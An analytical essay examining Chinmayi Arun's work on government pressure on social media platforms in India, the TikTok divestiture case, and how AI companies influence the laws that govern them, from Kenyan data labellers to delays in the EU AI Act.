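A government can send a company a written order, which the company may obey or challenge. The company may also send a copy to Lumen, a public database of takedown demands, or count the order in a transparency report. Arun told the New York Times, in remarks reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2021), that it is "a cop-out" for a company to say it has no choice but to obey a law that it knows interferes with human freedom. When India ordered Twitter in 2021 to block posts about a long protest by farmers, Twitter suspended some accounts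 but refused to act against journalists, activists and politicians.

Even this route offers users less than it seems to. India's blocking rules require confidentiality, which discourages companies from publishing the orders. Twitter challenged a series of them in court in 2022, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case the following year and fined the company five million rupees. Users may at least learn that their posts have been withheld. A writer in Tech Policy Press' *Silencing Kashmir* describes receiving emails about tweets that the platform had agreed to withhold, including one that accused India of caging Kashmir's population to make way for settlers.

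A company can also restrict posts without any order, by writing an internal policy that marks a kind of speech as illegal in India and having its reviewers restrict posts that match. Arun said that companies had flagged constitutionally protected speech about Kashmir this way. This leaves no order to publish or contest, and the companies' appeals systems covered their own content rules but not their compliance with local law. A government that hints at what it dislikes may therefore get more speech removed than it could lawfully order.

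It can be hard to tell whether a particular post about Kashmir is lawful. India's anti-terrorism law makes supporting secession an offence, but in 1995 the Supreme Court acquitted two men who had shouted separatist slogans in a public place without causing any disorder. A judge would consider the words and circumstances of each post, while a platform's internal policy covers the whole category and so is likely to catch lawful posts along with unlawful ones.

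Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies go further than the law requires. Good Authority recounts that in April 2021, Facebook temporarily hid posts calling on Prime Minister Modi to resign over the pandemic, after the Indian government had ordered it to block a narrower set. Facebook said it had made a mistake. That may be true, but users had no way to check because no order covered the extra posts.

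Companies have become somewhat more open since then. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company notifies users of restrictions under local law in close to 100% of cases, after the Board pressed it to do so. This improvement concerned formal government reports, though, and a user who learns that a post is "illegal" in India still needs somewhere to dispute that.

### What the Oversight Board can review

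Arun was hopeful about the Oversight Board in other respects. She called it perhaps the most interesting development in social media self-regulation in a decade, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020). The legal scholar Kate Klonick, who had studied its creation from inside Facebook, saw great potential for users to gain a right to fair procedure. But in October 2019, before the Board had heard a case, Arun and the Argentine free speech scholar Agustina Del Campo warned in Scroll.in that it would do little for Kashmiris. The Board could review decisions Facebook made under the company's community standards, but it could not overrule Facebook if the company wrongly concluded that Indian law required it to silence calls for self-determination.

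The 2020 bylaws confirmed this by excluding from the Oversight Board's review posts that Facebook had blocked after a valid report of illegality, rather than under its own standards. They also excluded posts that were unlawful in a relevant country if restoring them could expose the company or its employees to criminal liability or adverse government action. The bylaws that the Board published in June 2025 still list "Legal Obligations" among the limits on its review. The exclusion favours governments that can credibly threaten a company, because the risk of government action is itself a ground for excluding a post from review.

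Whether the Oversight Board can review a removal therefore depends largely on which rule the company cites. In 2021 the Board overturned Facebook's removal of a post that criticised India's ruling party and the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS. It could review the case because Facebook had removed the post under its own policy on dangerous organisations. If Facebook had marked the post as illegal in India, the Board would probably have had to refuse the case. The Board can also review some removals that officials request. In 2022 it was able to restore a music video that Meta had taken down at the request of the London police, because Meta had again acted under its own standards.

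Facebook could have asked the Board for advice on dealing with governments, but openDemocracy's *Will Facebook respect international rights or the whims of angry rulers?* noted at the time that it had not done so about demands from India, Myanmar and Palestine in the first half of 2021. The Board has since begun to look at disabled accounts, an area that Arun found closed in the Trump case, and was taking comments on them in June 2026. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group in Beirut, told the Board that users must get reasons when their accounts are disabled and a way to challenge the decision, and that the public should know when a company has acted at a government's request.

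### Local staff as "hostages"

India's 2021 rules made it harder for companies to refuse. A social media company with more than five million registered users in India must employ a compliance officer, a round-the-clock contact for the police, and a grievance officer, all resident there. The compliance officer can be personally liable if the company fails in its legal duties. Companies that do not comply also risk losing their safe harbour.

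An executive in California who refuses an order risks a fine or a ban, while an employee in Delhi might go to prison. Arun called this "the hostage problem", a term she credited to Nicole Wong, a former lawyer for Google and Twitter. Twitter believed the danger was real. It described a police raid on its Delhi office in May 2021 as intimidation, and it tried to appoint a law firm in place of an employee, which the Indian government would not accept. WhatsApp had already agreed to a local presence during its negotiations over the lynchings.

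Arun concluded that a company should not appoint local staff in a state that tends to press platforms to restrict people's rights. This is good advice for the employee's safety, but users can lose the whole service if a company follows it. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X (formerly Twitter) after the company closed its office there and refused to name a legal representative. Service returned in October, after X appointed one and paid its fines. The European Union also requires foreign platforms to have a representative whom regulators can hold liable, although this can be a law firm. Arun accepts that a democracy may reasonably want somebody to hold accountable, but she objects to how India's government uses such a requirement. Much depends on whether a company can go to an independent court before its employee is in danger.

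The staffing duties were still in place in 2026, and companies had less time to resist. The 2021 rules gave them 36 hours to remove material after an official notice or court order. An amendment that took effect in February 2026 cut this to three hours, hardly enough time for a lawyer to review an order, let alone ask a judge to stop it. Since 2024, officials have also been able to send notices through Sahyog, a government portal, without following the procedure for blocking orders under section 69A. The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the portal in September 2025.

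Since early 2023, users have been able to appeal a platform's decision to a Grievance Appellate Committee. The central government appoints its three members. Users can therefore challenge a company that wrongly calls a post illegal, but a Kashmiri critic of the government would be asking the government's appointees to overrule a company that was trying to please the government.

Arun does not trust the companies to fill the gap either, because they could lose access to one of their biggest markets or regulators could delay a new venture. She also fears that if the companies won in court, judges might leave decisions about speech entirely to them, and citizens' constitutional rights would then depend on what suited a business.

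### TikTok and the right to foreign platforms

In these Indian disputes, a government put pressure on American companies. In *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure*, Arun (2026) considered *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, in which the American government did the same to a Chinese company. The US Supreme Court decided the case in January 2025.

Congress had passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it shut out of American app stores and hosting services. The Court held unanimously that the law, as applied to TikTok, did not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny, under which a law stands if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech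 than necessary. The government's interest was in stopping China from using its control over ByteDance to collect the personal data of some 170 million American users.

The government made a broader security case, telling the courts that China gathers data on Americans for intelligence purposes, that Chinese law obliges companies to hand data over, and that the Communist Party has a committee inside ByteDance. It also argued that TikTok would manipulate what Americans saw if Beijing asked it to. The Supreme Court relied only on the data collection argument, and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone.

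Arun's main objection is that the Court undercounted the speech at stake. She treats widely used platforms as communicative infrastructure, the systems through which people exchange ideas and form groups, which also affect people who don't use them. She thinks the Court missed three ways that TikTok serves Americans' speech. Its videos circulate on other platforms and in the press. As a foreign platform whose design came out of China's very competitive market for short videos, it offers ways to communicate that American companies had not developed. It also makes its rivals change, as Instagram did when it turned to short video, and so affects people who have never opened TikTok.

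Arun's legal argument starts from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office had detained a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, under a law that made people request "communist propaganda" before they could receive it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened Americans' right to receive ideas from abroad. Arun extends this reasoning from ideas to the means of exchanging them. Lamont could only read the magazine, whereas people who watch a TikTok video also help the algorithm predict what similar people may want to see, and can reply or make their own version. The same videos on an American app would not let people take part in the same way, so Arun argues that a forced change of owner burdens speech even if every video survives. She cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how much an owner can change.

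The comparison with *Lamont* is weakest on security. A magazine cannot record where its readers live or whom they know, and the American Post Office delivered it. The law in *Lamont* also singled out mail for its political content, while the Court treated the TikTok law as content-neutral. Arun's argument strengthens the case against the TikTok law, but it doesn't show that the government's security interest is weak.

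Arun is replying in part to Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who argued in *The Regulation of Foreign Platforms* (2022) that restricting foreign technology companies was nothing new. The United States has long limited foreign ownership or control of banks, airlines, shipping and broadcasting, because a hostile state could exploit a service that the whole country depends on. Sitaraman would treat technology platforms the same way. Calling TikTok infrastructure may even help his argument, since a hostile owner becomes more dangerous as a society depends more on the system.

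Arun answers that infrastructure for speech is different because public debate depends on having several kinds of it. She argues that the old limits on foreign broadcasters came from a shortage of radio frequencies and a fear of interference with military signals, neither of which applies to an app. She accepts that governments should regulate foreign platforms, but wants them to regulate the harm itself. They could give companies a legal duty of loyalty to their users, make platforms work with one another, enforce competition law, and add specific security rules. She considers foreign ownership a poor guide to danger because American companies also want access to foreign markets and could also create security risks.

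Narrow rules are better if somebody can enforce them. TikTok had offered to store Americans' data with Oracle, an American company, and to let outsiders inspect its software. The government replied that it couldn't trust ByteDance to comply and couldn't detect every breach. If the government was right, a rule against sending data to China would have done little good, and only a change of owner would have worked. Arun criticises the courts for deferring to the government's view of the threat, but she does not explain how a regulator would catch a secret transfer of data.

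In January 2026 a group of investors that included Oracle took control of TikTok's American business, but ByteDance kept the recommendation algorithm and licensed it to the business. Arun thinks this may preserve some of what made the app distinctive. The license also makes Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar who had defended the law, doubt that the deal removes the security risk.

Arun also applies the argument to chatbots, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of foreign conditions shaping a product. Its engineers had limited access to the most advanced chips and found ways to manage with less. A chatbot's answers also circulate well beyond the app, and rivals copy what works. Her argument about association applies less well to chatbots, because their users are usually not talking to each other. The TikTok law may not cover a simple chatbot, since it applies to apps where users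 can see each other's posts. DeepSeek has also released models that anyone can download, so an American company can run them on its own servers without sending users' conversations to China. This option, which TikTok's users did not have, makes a narrow rule about data much easier to defend for chatbots than a ban.

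## How AI companies influence the laws that govern them

In her main article on AI, *The Silicon Valley Effect* (2025), Arun argues that the most powerful AI companies shape both the law on AI and the debate about what that law should do. She says they do this to protect their business, and that it draws attention away from the people they harm. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she drafted the article in 2023 and 2024, so much of it predates Donald Trump's second term and the events that now test her argument.

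### From foreign markets to favourable laws

The argument starts with competition, which leads AI companies to spread their suppliers and markets over many countries with different laws in order to cut costs and find customers. A company can often do in one country what another forbids, and the people it exploits or experiments on tend to be those with the least legal protection. The business brings in money for lobbying and gives the company access to officials. The company can then influence what regulators worry about, and later the statutes and treaties that governments write. If those laws allow its practices to continue, the company grows and has more to spend on further lobbying.

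Arun therefore expects the industry to overwhelm even some regulators that can resist it at first. She thinks other scholars overlook this because those who study the political economy of technology tend to recommend local regulation, while those who study global technology law tend to focus on states.

Arun's (2025) book review for Lawfare, *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, describes how a company can collect whatever data it likes where data protection law is weak, then use contract and trade secret law to keep exclusive control of it. These examples are evidence that existing law protects the companies' practices, but not that the companies wrote that law, since contracts and trade secrets are much older than the technology industry.

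California's Proposition 22 is better evidence of companies making law. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million promoting this ballot measure, which voters passed. It let the firms treat their drivers as independent contractors, without most of the protections that employees have. But the firms changed the law at home, so the case does not support the claim that companies move harmful practices abroad.

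Arun also says that companies lobby the World Trade Organization. For years the United States backed a digital trade clause there that would have limited governments' power to demand a company's source code as a condition of doing business. Such a clause could stop a later government from inspecting an algorithm, even if its voters wanted it to. In October 2023 the US trade representative withdrew support for the clause despite industry objections, and the text that most participants accepted in 2024 left it out. The clause shows how a treaty could protect a company's practices, but also that one strong state could block that protection.

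The history of American internet law suggests that the process can begin with a government. Congress passed section 230, a broad safe harbour for online services, in 1996, two years before Google was founded. Legislators wanted an internet industry and wrote law that helped one grow. Companies did not need global power to get that law, though they have defended it ever since, as Arun would expect.

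### Corporate imperialism

Arun (2024), in *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, had already explained the economic side of the argument. She begins with Facebook's head of public policy in India, who had one assistant and a small office in a shared workspace when they first met. A couple of years later, the executive had a luxury hotel suite and a growing team of lawyers and policy specialists. Within five years, the team was large enough to have its own office in central Delhi.

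This shows how much Facebook was willing to spend on influence, but not how much influence it gained. The company lost its fight over Free Basics despite a huge public campaign.

Arun uses the term "corporate imperialism" for companies' expansion across borders in search of markets, labour and data where the law is permissive. She draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that imperialism began when capitalists came up against national limits to their growth. Companies can plan further ahead than politicians, who face election cycles, and can move out of the territory that politicians govern.

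Some of the labour is physical, such as mining lithium in South America or cobalt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where children risk their lives in the mines. Other workers prepare the data. OpenAI used Kenyan workers, hired through the outsourcing company Sama, to label toxic text for ChatGPT so that software could learn to recognise such material and filter it out. The workers earned less than $2 an hour and read descriptions of abuse for hours, with little time to decide on each one. They said the counselling was inadequate, which Sama disputed.

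Arun's other examples concern markets and experiments. In the Argentine province of Salta, the Ministry of Early Childhood worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls and young women were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. Critics asked why it looked only at women, how the data could show a cause of pregnancy, and what officials would do with the predictions. Microsoft also seems to have tested its Bing chatbot, "Sydney", in India. Indian users reported disturbing conversations, but the company apparently paid little attention until a New York Times columnist described one.

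Salta fits the argument less well than Kenya does. The provincial government was Microsoft's partner, so the company did not need to get around a weak regulator. A stricter law would have helped only if someone independent of the ministry could enforce it.

Arun compares harmful AI products to pesticides. When the United States bans a pesticide, manufacturers can still sell it in countries that allow it. People there bear most of the harm, but some of the pesticide returns to Americans on imported produce. AI could similarly cause harm in the United States. The country once listed Nelson Mandela as a terrorist, and a system trained on an old list might still flag him and people connected with him. Arun wants powerful states to look for "the algorithmic equivalent of DDT", an insecticide that most countries have agreed to restrict.

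The comparison with DDT explains why a rich country might care about what its companies export, but it is less helpful in deciding what to ban. DDT is the same chemical on every farm, but facial recognition software can check a passport or identify people at a protest. A treaty on AI would so have to restrict particular uses, which inspectors would find harder to check than a shipment of chemicals.

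### If Kenya protected its data labellers

Suppose Kenya made labelling firms pay workers more, limit the time they spend on violent material, and provide proper counselling. A contractor in Nairobi would have to charge more, and an AI company could give the next contract to a firm in another country. Kenyans would lose the jobs, and workers elsewhere would do them on the old terms. That country's government would also have a reason not to copy Kenya's law.

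Kenyan workers have tried to get such protection. *Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (de Souza, Mukiri Smith and Taylor, 2024) cites a 2023 petition that asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama and to regulate technology work. Tech Policy Press' *Technology, Labor Rights, and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa* describes how Facebook content moderators took a related complaint to a Nairobi labour court. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that moderation work for Meta had moved to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits. This is close to what Arun predicts, although the pressure came from courts instead of a new statute.

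A company won't always leave, though. Time magazine reported that OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total and paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama had other costs to cover, but OpenAI could easily have afforded better pay. Companies also choose a country for its workers' skills. In Context's *Q&A*, the researcher Mark Graham described East Africa's data workers as relatively well educated and English-speaking, and not every country with weak labour law has such workers.

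Arun concludes that regulators need to coordinate across borders. An agreement among all the countries that supply labour would be very hard to reach, because any country that stayed out could attract the contracts. Regulating the companies that buy the labour would be easier. If the United States and the European Union made every company that sells AI there responsible for conditions throughout its supply chain, moving a contract from Nairobi to Accra would not change the company's duties.

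The EU passed a law of roughly this kind in 2024. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies, including foreign ones with enough European sales, to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers. Graham called EU law the "last best hope" for data workers. But the EU has since postponed the directive and narrowed it to far fewer companies. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, it also promised to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. European manufacturers wanted a weaker law too, and AI was a small part of the dispute over it.

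Ha-Chi Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines possible models from other fields, including compensation for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. The nuclear treaties make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault and require it to have insurance or other funds. A similar rule could make an AI developer liable for harm to its labellers, whichever contractor employed them. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Soviet Union had not joined a nuclear liability treaty when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to victims abroad.

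National courts can sometimes act without a treaty. In April 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya over posts that allegedly led to ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Arun welcomed the ruling on Bluesky as "a transnational approach for a transnational company". If the claimants win, they will still have to collect any damages from a company that keeps most of its assets outside Kenya.

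### The Brussels Effect and data colonialism

The name "Silicon Valley Effect" echoes the "Brussels Effect", a term from Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, who discusses her work in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Empires*. The Brussels Effect begins with a strict European rule. The EU market is too valuable to leave, and a company may find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to run a separate version for Europe. Other governments may then copy the rule, sometimes with support from companies that already comply. Roberts (2026), in *The First Amendment and Global Online Speech*, describes American platforms as operating "under the shadow of European regulation" while members of Congress investigate alleged European censorship.

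Bradford describes the EU writing rules that companies then spread. Arun is more interested in what companies do before a rule exists, when they can still influence its content. Bradford also describes three digital empires, with regulation led by the market in the US, by rights in Europe and by the state in China. Arun calls Silicon Valley a fourth empire.

Both effects can operate at once, because a company may follow Europe's privacy law worldwide while lobbying against Europe's next law. But they apply best to different activities. The Brussels Effect depends on a company finding it expensive to treat countries differently, which may be true of how it trains a large model. The movement of harmful practices that Arun describes happens when different treatment is cheap, as it is for labelling. A European rule that covered only labellers in Europe would therefore do little for those in Kenya.

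Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term "data colonialism" for the appropriation of human life by turning it into data. They present this as a new form of colonialism, with the same stages of exploration, expansion, exploitation and extermination as the old one. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* notes that their 2018 article has more than 2,000 citations, and that the language of empire has displaced the earlier language of mind control in writing about technology.

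Arun admires Couldry and Mejias's book *Data Grab* but makes three criticisms. First, she objects that comparing data to stolen land or oil suggests that it exists in a raw form before anyone collects it. She thinks recording data is more like rebuilding a fishing community's town without a pier, because whoever designs the database decides which categories people must fit. Second, she thinks the book should say more about the miners, labellers and others whose work the data economy depends on. Third, she finds Couldry and Mejias too hopeful about law, which they treat mostly as a defence against companies, although law also made slavery and the seizure of land possible.

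Arun's own term, corporate imperialism, is about why companies expand and how they get favourable law, whereas data colonialism can include China's state-controlled system. This makes her account more useful to a regulator, who needs to know whose conduct to change. But "imperialism" may suggest more power than the companies have. In a review essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman compares them to the East India Company, which had its own army and controlled half of world trade. He accepts that today's companies may lack that kind of power, but thinks their cultural and political influence may be greater.

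### "One election away"

Arun wrote that even "strong" states are "one election away from vulnerability". In November 2024 Americans elected Trump, who revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts that technology executives had a more prominent place at the inauguration than the incoming cabinet, and that Trump offered Elon Musk an office next to the White House. Musk had spent more than $250 million on the election.

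All this shows that the industry had access to the president, but not that its access changed the policy. Months before the election, Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order. Many Republicans already disliked regulation, and executives may have supported Trump for that reason.

The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI is stronger evidence, because companies wanted a particular law and came fairly close to getting it. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. Chen's *The “Washington Effect” Could Decide the AI Race* describes federal laws that override state ones as a long-standing industry strategy. At a hearing on the ban, industry speakers repeatedly cited European regulation as a warning.

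The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, of which almost 150 became law. These laws may not be strict, but their number is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controls legislatures. In September, California, where many of the companies are based, passed a law on the most advanced models. Anthropic endorsed it and industry associations opposed it, so the companies did not agree on what they wanted. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

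By May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering an order to vet advanced models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsletter May 10 2026* (2026). One contributor, Emma Hatheway, replied that review without consequences is not real oversight, and criticised processes that the government designs with the companies under review. Arun's argument is a reason to examine such arrangements closely, because a company may welcome a rule it helped to write. But the companies know their models best, so a regulator that refused to consult them might write a worse rule.

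### Europe delays its AI rules

On 10 November 2025, Arun wrote on Bluesky that she did not "enjoy being right", but had predicted that the Silicon Valley Effect would eventually overpower even strong jurisdictions. She did not say what had prompted the post. That week, newspapers were reporting that the European Commission planned to weaken and delay parts of the EU's AI Act. On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 or August 2027 to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

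American companies had been asking for lighter rules, and Chen notes that they lobbied the Commission to keep its AI rules "as simple as possible". In earlier documents, which Time published in 2023, OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. The final Act gave such models a separate set of duties. This partly matches what OpenAI wanted, but other companies and some governments wanted similar changes.

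The delay has other plausible causes. The bodies writing the technical standards for compliance had missed their deadline, so companies would have had to meet the duties without detailed guidance. European politicians also worried that regulation was holding back their own industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Because European companies also wanted a delay, it is weak evidence of Silicon Valley's power. Arun could reply that American companies had spent years shaping the debate in which Europeans came to see regulation as a threat to growth.

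In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. A day or so earlier, Vice President J.D. Vance had attacked "onerous international rules" on American companies at a summit in Paris. The Commission said it expected no agreement on the directive, which had been stuck for more than two years. It could hardly have made the decision in response to so recent a speech. It may well have had American pressure in mind, but the timing doesn't prove this.

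### Governments with their own aims

Chen explains Europe's retreat differently, by what he calls the "Washington Effect". In his account, technology companies have gained great influence over the Trump administration, but it is the American state that puts pressure on other countries. In May 2025, while talks over digital taxes and technology rules were deadlocked, Trump threatened 50% tariffs on European imports, which companies could lobby for but only a government could threaten. Technology companies disliked Trump's tariffs in general, so the administration was not simply carrying out their wishes.

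Arun and Chen would both expect Europe to weaken its rules, since Washington and the companies wanted that. Disputes between Washington and the companies reveal more about who has power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which has cost the chip designer Nvidia billions of dollars. In The Week's *A new world order* (2025), an interviewee recalled that Nvidia had promised enormous investment in American AI infrastructure and seemed to have persuaded Trump not to ban sales of its H20 chip to China, but the ban came anyway. Nvidia had enough influence to win back permission that summer, but the government required it to promise 15% of the revenue in return.

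Military contracts show a similar conflict. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a senior Pentagon official reviewed contracts for advanced AI in autumn 2025 and found their limits on military use too onerous. Here the company's terms restricted the state, which wanted more permissive ones. Arun's account of companies seeking weak rules does not cover this, although her earlier work on Facebook allows for companies with conflicting aims. The Berkman Klein Center announced that she would discuss a new book by Anthropic's Matt Botvinick at an event on AI and political freedom in November 2026.

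Chinese companies fit the economic half of her argument well. They compete at home, look for customers abroad and sell systems that some other countries would restrict. In *The Beijing Effect*, Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz find that Chinese companies are the main drivers of China's influence on data governance abroad, through the networks and online services they supply. They studied one host country over four years and conclude that a data sovereignty law may not give a developing country real control of its data, because the Chinese party-state keeps varying degrees of control over the suppliers.

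That control makes the legal half harder to apply. A Chinese company may influence a foreign government's law while doing what Beijing wants, and it has much less freedom than an American company to oppose its own government in public. Chinese companies still have some influence at home. Regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 after companies and scholars commented on them. But in 2020 regulators also halted the financial company Ant's stock market listing days before it was due, after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them.

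In her 2026 essay on TikTok, Arun described the major Chinese platforms as the only ones that give Americans an alternative to public debate organised by an American "tech oligarchy". If competition drives every large technology company to seek permissive laws, a Chinese company might weaken Silicon Valley's control over American debate and still exploit workers or sell surveillance systems elsewhere.
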